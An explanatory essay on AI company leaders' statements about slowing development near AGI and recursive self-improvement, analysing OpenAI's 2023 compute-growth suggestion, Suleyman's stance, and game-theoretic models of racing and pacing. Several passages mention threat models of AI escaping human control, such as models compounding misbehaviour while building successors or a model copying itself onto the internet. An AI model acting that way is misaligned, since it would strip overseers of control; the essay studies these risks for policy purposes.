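# What AI company leaders have said about slowing down near AGI and recursive self-improvement, and what their companies did

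## What slowing down can mean, and how to read a promise to do it

Since 2022, the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that AI development might have to slow down, or should, as it approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Some have said the same of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Meanwhile, their companies have kept training frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. A promise to slow down is easy to make, and it is often hard to tell what such a statement commits anyone to, because "slowing down" can mean several quite different things.

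Most of the statements come from a few people. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he co-founded as DeepMind. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, heads Microsoft AI. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, leads xAI, which makes Grok.

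### Three stages of recursive self-improvement

The recent statements are mostly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the work of building better AI, so each generation speeds up the next. People use the term for very different amounts of automation.

At the early stage, people design the model, run the training and decide what to try, while an existing model helps by drafting code or looking for bugs. OpenAI described something like this when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. In the announcement, quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI said its staff had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones.

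At a later stage, AI does most of the work and people supervise. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

The end point is full recursive self-improvement, where AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with little or no human involvement. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not yet reached that point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

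AI could speed up model building far more by doing all of the work than by doing most of it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people keep a tenth of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job goes ten times faster. If people keep a hundredth, it goes a hundred times faster. If people do none of the work, this limit disappears. Favaro and Clark expect that the pace would then depend on the supply of compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) and the rate at which AI finds better ways to use it.

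The other worry is control. People who review each step can notice and correct faults. Favaro and Clark fear that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave AI's growing role in building the next generation as one of his two reasons for slowing down now. A company that waited for full automation before slowing down would be trying to slow down when its staff had the least control over the pace.

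People disagree about how much acceleration to expect. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much that would speed up progress in capabilities.

### What exactly would slow down

A limit on compute growth, which OpenAI suggested in 2023, caps how much more computing power each new training run may use than the last. It is attractive because inspectors can count chips, but companies keep getting more out of the same chips. Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, explained the effect in a video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. With a fourfold "compute multiplier", 25 units of computing train a model that used to take 100, and 100 units train one that would have taken 400. A company could therefore advance quickly without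 increasing its compute.

A limit on capability growth instead slows the rate at which models improve without halting training, which is what "pacing" usually means. Under Amodei's version, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave reliably as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm this. Such a limit requires someone to measure how capable a model is and decide what rate of improvement is too fast.

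A pause in training stops it for a time, which is very different from pacing. At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a slower pace, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

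A company that delays a model's release can still use the model internally. TIME's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) described companies restricting access to their most capable models, including Claude Mythos, for fear of misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own staff were already using Mythos. The company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Withholding a model from customers does nothing to slow recursive self-improvement if the company's own researchers can use it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in a June 2026 thread that Willison reproduced that a laboratory that has the best model and wants a slowdown should bar itself from using that model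 for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard opposes slowing down and meant this as a test of those who say they support it.

A ban on one capability doesn't restrict anything else. Amodei's November essay lists pacing the frontier and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement as separate principles for legislation. A company could obey the speed limits by keeping people in charge of its research and still improve its models as fast as those people could manage.

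### Informal statements and five questions to put to them

Most of what the leaders have said about slowing down is informal, in essays, interviews, testimony to legislators, social media posts and company blogs. Formal safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are company policies that set out what the company must do when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. An interview answer has no such procedure behind it, and the speaker can abandon the position without telling anyone.

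Companies can break formal promises too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned in comments on a draft California report that companies may have stronger reasons to break voluntary commitments as their models improve, because a more capable model earns more and delaying it costs more. CDT (2025) cited a press report that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish a report with every significant new model.

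Five questions bring out what any of these statements amounts to.

1. What triggers the slowdown? It might be a test result, a stage of recursive self-improvement or the speaker's own judgement. "Close to AGI" fixes no day.
2. Who must act? A chief executive can bind one company. Many of the statements ask something of rivals, of Congress or of China.
3. On what condition? A conditional offer has the form "we would slow down if the others did, and if we could check", which is roughly what Anthropic said in June 2026.
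4. What would it cost the speaker? Connor Martin observed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A company with that in prospect gives up a great deal by slowing. A company whose next model is not ready gives up very little by delaying it.
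5. How could anyone check? One way is for companies to state their plans before training starts, including who will test the model, so that outsiders can compare the plan with what happened. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) makes the case for this.

In his November essay, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an enormous promise, because Anthropic would have to stop even if its rivals did not, and would give up most of its business. But the promise depends on what Anthropic believes, so nobody outside the company could ever show that Anthropic had broken it.

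### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call words of this kind cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that the listener cannot verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still carry information. In one of their examples, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and a recruit knows her own ability. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she says "my ability is high".

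Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about what somebody plans to do. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

The alternative is to make the message expensive. In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The report describes four kinds:

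- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public pledge to test models.
- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as when somebody builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs come later, for example through continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs also fall at the outset, but the sender can earn them back, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

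On this definition, a chief executive's essay commits its author to some extent, since readers may hold the author to it. How much depends on how precise the promise was. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for a related property, how hard it is to send a signal without performing the act that goes with it. An essay in favour of caution is easy to fake, much easier than giving an outside evaluator an employee's access to the company's systems.

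### Two companies, with numbers

Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow or race before seeing what the other does. The payoffs below are from Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, with the choices relabelled. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B slows, A gets 7 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 5 by slowing and 6 by racing. A gets one more by racing in either case, and B's position is the same, so both race and get 6 when they could have had 7. If A announces, "I will slow if you do," neither side's incentives change. Even if B believes it, B's best reply is to race and get 8, and A would still rather race if B slowed.

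Inspection and penalties can change these payoffs. Suppose a company that races while its partner slows has a probability *q* of being caught, and loses *F* if it is. Cheating then brings 8 − *qF* on average, against 7 for keeping the bargain, so the bargain holds if *qF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, for example, the chance of detection must be greater than one in four. Inspection and penalties have no effect unless they are used together. If *qF* is high enough, each company does better by slowing when the other slows, but it still does better by racing when the other races.

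That is the structure of the stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for it are these:

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here A prefers to slow if B slows (9 against 8) and to race if B races (7 against 0). Both companies slowing and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing brings A 9*p* on average and racing brings 7 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above 7/8. If A puts the chance at 80%, it races. If a promise from B raises that estimate to 90%, A slows, and B, expecting that, has reason to keep its promise.

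Farrell and Rabin discuss an objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann. B's promise is self-committing but not self-signaling. Even if B planned to race, it would want A to slow down, because B would then get 8 rather than 7. Aumann concludes that A should ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but still suspect that talking would do a good deal to help A and B coordinate on slowing down.

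Checking also helps in the stag hunt, by making trust less risky. If A could spot B racing early and catch up in time, so that slowing alone brought A 5 instead of 0, slowing would be worth it at any *p* above 2/3. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, call this low exposure, one of five factors they expect to make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The other four are also in the table: high trust is a high *p*, a large shared upside raises the 9, a small advantage from cheating lowers the 8, and a large shared loss if everybody races lowers the 7.

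Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But a company that would slow down given that assurance is in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would gain by racing even if it knew the other would slow down. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because the technology is so dangerous.

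The size of the danger does matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a race, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms start level with safety work and race together instead of keeping to speed *g*, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that keeps to *g* while its rival races gives up more growth than that, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow down too.

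Those two amounts are the thresholds for the hazard of racing, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, they are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, so neither gains from a promise to slow. Above 1, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never will. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 in which one firm has a small lead. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.3448 by racing at once. If the rival will also slow after drawing level, the leader does better by slowing. Nobody knows the hazard for the real companies, so the result does not show which case applies to them.

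It also assumes that each firm can see how far the other has progressed, but companies work with models they have not released. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it, pacing at intermediate levels of risk is sustainable only if the delay is short. If the delay is long, a firm can race unseen and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Both firms may still prefer pacing to racing, but neither can rely on the other to pace, which puts them back in something like the prisoner's dilemma. As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who can report on a model before the company releases it.

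## OpenAI in 2023: a suggested limit on the growth of compute

In February 2023, about three months after it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI published the essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Most of the essay is about building AGI and releasing it gradually, so that people have time to adjust. In a paragraph on outside checks, OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might one day limit how fast their use of compute grows. Thousands of people then signed an open letter saying that the time for such a limit had already come, and in May OpenAI returned to the idea in a different form.

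### The wording of the two texts

In the February essay, OpenAI wrote that "at some point, it may be important" for developers to get independent review before they train new systems, and for the leading developers to agree on a limit to how fast they increase the "compute used for creating new models".

Nearly every phrase is open-ended. "At some point" gives no date or triggering event. "May be important" is weaker than "will be", and much weaker than "we will". The limit depends on an agreement, so OpenAI would not have to do anything until its rivals joined. Because the limit applies to the rate of growth, compute could still rise every year, only more slowly. It also covers only compute for "creating" models, which excludes the chips used to answer customers' questions and may or may not include those used to run experiments.

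Elsewhere in the essay, OpenAI was a little firmer. It thought a slower takeoff, meaning a slower transition from the first AGI to much more capable systems, would be easier to make safe, and that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". Society might need the extra time to adapt even if solving the technical problems did not require it. OpenAI was considering AGI that could speed up its own progress, which is recursive self-improvement. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. But it did not say which junctures were critical or what the standards should be, and it thought that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable.

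On 22 May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever returned to the subject in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They therefore argued that the leading developers would need "some degree of coordination". They suggested that governments could set up a joint project, or that the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year".

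| | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What would grow more slowly | Compute used to create new models | Capability at the frontier |
| How firmly OpenAI put it | It "may be important" | Coordination is needed, and this is one of "many ways" to get it |
| Trigger | "At some point" | None given |
| Permitted growth | No figure | "A certain rate per year", with no figure |
| Who would agree | The most advanced efforts | The leading efforts, OpenAI included |
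| Who would check | Independent auditors, with governments able to see large training runs | An international agency with powers of inspection |

The May text goes furthest beyond the February one in the last row. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any AI effort above some threshold of capability or compute would have to admit the new body's inspectors, undergo audits and accept restrictions on deployment. Companies could start on parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

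The three founders hoped that the agency could do much of its work by tracking compute and energy use. But the agreement would limit capability, and nobody had a formula for converting those measurements into a measure of capability.

The same text ends by arguing that preventing anyone from building superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and more and more groups are trying. The founders wrote that stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

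Falling costs and a growing number of developers are problems for a growth limit too. If anybody can soon afford to build a dangerous system, an agreement among four or five companies won't prevent one for long. The founders could reply that a ban must bind everyone permanently, while a limit has to last only some years and bind only the few efforts at the frontier, which are hard to hide because they need so many chips. That seems right to me only while frontier systems stay expensive to build, which is a reason to agree on a limit early.

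### The pause letter and Altman's answer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, between the two OpenAI texts. The letter quoted OpenAI's sentence about compute and replied: "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if those actors could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

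The signatories wanted much more than OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had spoken of slowing the growth of compute at some unspecified time, while they wanted an immediate six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Their proposal was also vague, since the letter doesn't say how to measure how "powerful" a model is.

Altman first answered the letter at an event at MIT on 13 April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with "parts of the thrust" and said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between training it and releasing it. But he thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier draft had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it would not do "for some time". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also complained that the letter ignored the safety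 problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

A month later he gave a fuller answer under oath, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months or longer, Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training, rather than a "calendar-clock pause", because he did not know what anyone would do when the six months ran out. He expected that OpenAI would at times find something it didn't understand and need to pause, but said it had seen nothing like that yet. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

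That last remark makes his refusal odd. A six-month pause starting when the letter was published would have ended in late September 2023, and by Altman's account OpenAI would not begin GPT-5 before the middle of November. OpenAI would have given up little by promising to wait until September. The pause proposed in the letter would still have added verification, covered rivals, and kept OpenAI from changing its mind halfway. It might also have covered models that were better than GPT-4 but were not GPT-5. But if Altman was mainly worried about what OpenAI would lose by pausing, his own timetable had mostly removed that concern. His stated objection, that a date is a poor trigger, is reasonable, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI had offered a better trigger for its own proposal.

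Even some signatories did not want the letter followed exactly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing, said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally". He would rather have stopped companies from releasing models to a hundred million people without an outside safety review.

When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the license; safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet; and independent audits. None of these limits growth, because a company that passed the tests could scale up as fast as it liked. Altman also told Senator Richard Durbin that international standards were more workable than they sounded, given how few competitive chips there were and how much power the United States had over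 the companies supplying them. But he told Senator Peter Welch that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else got ahead.

*Governance of superintelligence* came out six days after the hearing. On 30 May, Altman and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) noted that the statement did not mention a pause, which was contentious.

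### What happened to compute

Scott Alexander raised an early objection to the February essay in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change superbly at some unspecified later date. He worried that such a company would wait for a final proof of crisis that never arrives. More than three years of figures are now available to check this concern.

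In April 2023 there was some reason to expect growth in compute to slow without any agreement. Altman himself expected growth in model size to slow, according to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. But model size is only one factor in training compute, which kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. Over the whole period that comes to a factor of about 10,000. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because chips now provide more compute per dollar.

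Those figures are for the industry's frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that OpenAI uses by converting the electrical power the company has disclosed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

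That is a 17-fold increase in two years. In 2025, about half of the capacity was used to serve users rather than for "creating new models". But even if OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2023 for research and training, the other half of the 2025 fleet would be more than eight times as much. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant growth this fast when it suggested a limit.

OpenAI plans to keep expanding its compute. Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In August 2026, it leased a campus with a planned capacity of 10 gigawatts (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is about five times the total power it was using at the end of 2025.

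OpenAI's spending forecasts fell and then rose. Altman had spoken of about $1.4 trillion, but in February 2026 the company told investors to expect roughly $600 billion through 2030. Mathew (2026), in *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion*, attributed the lower figure to more grounded financial planning, so it may not reflect restraint. The forecast then rose to around $750 billion as OpenAI signed new agreements with cloud providers, according to OODA Loop (2026). The Financial Times found that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February figure may not have counted the same things, so part of the increase may be due to a different definition.

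Outside pressure to build less came from voters. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. Two days later OpenAI published a set of commitments. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company would pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades, draw less power when demand peaks, and stop using non-disclosure agreements to keep construction plans secret. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory. None of the reported commitments limits how much computing power OpenAI may add.

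In 2023, OpenAI said that a limit on the growth of compute might become important and that the leading developers would have to agree on it. The developers never agreed on a limit, and OpenAI had not promised to adopt one alone, so it has not broken a promise. When it paused some of its training in 2026, it acted alone and because of trouble with its own models. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did anything to bring about an agreement.

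### What a cap of two would have changed

OpenAI gave no figure for the limit. As a hypothetical example, the leading developers could have agreed to at most double their training compute each year from some starting date.

| Training compute (start = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 5 times a year | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Growing 4 times a year | 4 | 16 | 64 |
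| Capped at 2 times a year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

After three years, the capped developers would have 8 times the compute they started with, instead of 64 to 125 times. If the cap stayed in place, doubling every year would bring them to 64 times after six years and 125 times after about seven, a delay of three or four years. If the cap lapsed after the third year, they could catch up much faster, because chipmakers would have kept producing chips in the meantime.

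The table also shows why OpenAI would not adopt such a cap alone. If OpenAI had doubled its training compute each year while its rivals increased theirs fivefold, it would have had 40% as much as they did after one year and about 6% after three.

Growth in training compute may slow without any agreement. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers should reach that limit around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they use a large share of the total, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on how fast the industry can make more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training slowed to that rate, it would grow 16-fold in three years, only about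 twice the 8-fold growth allowed by a cap of doubling each year. Slower growth would therefore not be evidence that the companies had accepted the 2023 suggestion.

### Better algorithms

The usual objection to compute limits is that companies keep getting more out of the same chips. Under a cap that lets compute double each year, a fourfold "compute multiplier" of the kind Tom Brown described gives a company two years of permitted growth at once.

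The effect compounds. If better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves every year (again an invented number), a company that also doubles its chips every year has 6 times as much effective compute after one year and 216 times as much after three. To limit the growth in effective compute to a doubling each year, it would have to cut its physical compute by a third every year, which no AI company has suggested.

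Altman accepted the point at the Senate hearing. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the systems it covers, he said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way, but that it would have to come down "as we discover more efficient algorithms". If efficiency triples every year, the threshold has to fall to a twenty-seventh of its starting level in three years to keep covering the same capabilities, but it would then soon cover the startups, academics and open-source developers whom OpenAI wanted to leave alone.

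One better reply is that an uncapped company gets the new algorithms too. In the example above, if its compute grew fivefold a year, its effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and 3,375-fold over three years, compared with 216-fold under the cap. The uncapped company would still be about 16 times ahead, the same lead it would have without the new algorithms. The cap no longer guarantees a slow pace, but it still makes the pace much slower than it would have been.

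Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers do it partly by running experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A cap that counted only the final run would miss most of the total. A cap on all compute used for "creating new models", read broadly, would also slow the search for better algorithms, though nobody knows by how much. It would have to include the compute used to run AI agents that do AI research, which hardly anyone needed to think about in 2023.

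The May text avoids the objection by limiting capability, regardless of how a company achieves it. Altman also preferred this approach at the hearing, and suggested thresholds such as a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. A regulator could use those thresholds to tell whether a model had crossed a line, but limiting the growth of capability would require a scale to measure it on.

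Rough scales of capability now exist, such as Epoch AI's index, which combines benchmark results. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI could now write "no more than 6 points a year" where it once wrote "a certain rate". The difference between the two rates also supports the objection to compute limits, because training compute has grown along one steady trend since 2020, and capping it might not have prevented the speed-up. But such an index covers only models that somebody can test, so a company that kept its best model to itself would appear to comply with the limit.

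### Did OpenAI propose a figure or a forum?

The essay Keep the Future Human works through an example of a limit on total compute, whereas OpenAI had suggested a limit on its growth. The example sets a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the training of both counts toward the ceiling, but discarded trial models do not count. This ceiling would have left little room for growth. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half of the permitted amount. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled in just over five months on average, and one more doubling would bring the largest run to about the ceiling.

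OpenAI appears never to have put a number on either of its limits. Its proposal for a forum was more concrete, because the founders named an existing institution, the IAEA, as the model and sketched how companies and then countries could build up to such an agency. They did not draft an agreement, name a date or invite their rivals to a meeting, though they could have done any of these in 2023 without slowing down.

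OpenAI has a better record on disclosure than its competitors. Epoch AI found that OpenAI was the only frontier lab to have directly published its computing capacity over time in terms of power, which is the sort of information an inspector tracking energy would want.

OpenAI still gave no rate when it returned to the subject. In November 2025 it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he did not say what a responsible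 speed would be.

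## Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 to 2026: ruling out recursive self-improvement

While OpenAI was suggesting a limit on how fast AI advances, Mustafa Suleyman proposed ruling out AI that updates its own code without oversight. He said this to MIT Technology Review in September 2023, when he ran the startup Inflection AI. He kept that position when he moved to Microsoft, and has since widened it, saying that companies should stop building any AI they cannot align.

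### The rule of 2023 and the case against slowing down

Suleyman gave recursive self-improvement as an example of a boundary that AI should not cross, and suggested that work on it might need a license, as handling anthrax does. According to the interview's introduction, which OODA Loop (2023) reproduced, he wanted robust regulation and did not expect it to be hard to achieve.

The rule covered only self-improvement "without oversight", so a company could comply by supervising the work, and a license would allow its holder to do what others could not. *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, UC Santa Barbara's account of one of his talks, reports that he proposed banning electioneering by AI and the creation of digital counterfeit people, but called only for "limited recursive self-improvement".

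In another interview that year, with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said he saw no evidence that developers had to slow down capabilities because of a possible runaway intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement. He wanted listeners to distinguish a model that is dangerous in itself from one that helps malicious people do harm on a large scale. He also said the obsession with superintelligence had distracted policymakers, and advised campaigners to talk about misuse instead.

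Around the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Suleyman said he would not rule out a pause, and that people might have to consider one seriously within about five years.

The three positions are consistent. Someone can want to forbid unsupervised self-improvement and see no reason to slow AI in general, just as many countries ban human cloning without slowing the rest of biology. The 80,000 Hours remark was about the evidence in 2023, and the Bletchley remark was about what might happen by 2028.

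But Inflection gave up nothing by ruling out recursive self-improvement in 2023, because no company had a model that could usefully rewrite itself, whereas a general pause would have stopped its main work. Suleyman also named no test result that would change his mind about slowing down. By September 2026, following the rule meant giving up more, because leading laboratories were saying that AI able to improve autonomously was near, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported.

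### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 and announced a superintelligence team there on 6 November 2025. His accompanying essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), describes the team's goal as building very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to specialize in one domain, and works "within limits" rather than with a high degree of autonomy.

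His main example was medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO had solved 85% of the New England Journal of Medicine's case challenges, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. He expected a set of specialized systems like this to be easier to contain and align than one system that beats people at everything.

At about the same time, he called superintelligence an "anti-goal" on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast, even though he heads a superintelligence team. He was using the word in two senses. Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* reports that on the podcast he meant a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts beyond human oversight. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* summarizes the company's plan, under which Microsoft's version may not do any of these things. A medical system that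 outperforms every doctor but can do little else would not be superintelligence in the usual sense, which requires exceeding people in nearly every domain.

This goes further than the 2023 rule, which allowed self-improvement under supervision, because a system without the capacity to improve itself could not do so even when supervised. But Suleyman did not hold consistently to this stricter position. In December 2025, The National (2025) reported that he wanted to "regulate and limit" AI's ability to self-improve, which is closer to his 2023 position.

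Suleyman justified the restriction by saying that nobody knows how to control such a system. If a superintelligence keeps improving itself, he wrote, people will have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, startup and government will have to succeed. He said he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert who had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that.

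Specialization is a weaker safeguard against recursive self-improvement than against other dangers, because programming and AI research are themselves specialties. A system that could only design and train better models would satisfy Suleyman's preference for specialized AI, but it would be exactly the kind of system he wants to avoid. Preventing recursive self-improvement therefore depends mostly on the limits on autonomy and self-improvement.

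He did not present any of this as a slowdown. In an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he called himself an accelerationist who wanted to go as fast as possible, but said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control, for example by having models work in language that people understand rather than in the columns of numbers they use internally.

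That sacrifice may be smaller for Microsoft than for its rivals. Albergotti thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, but points out that Microsoft's business customers would happily accept average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. A model that does only what it is told is a better product for them.

### The promise to stop

In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he called containment and alignment "red lines", requirements a company must meet before releasing superintelligent tools.

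The first part of that promise applies during development and would stop Microsoft's own researchers from working on a dangerous system. The second applies only at release, which is too late if a system escapes control while those researchers are using it to build the next one.

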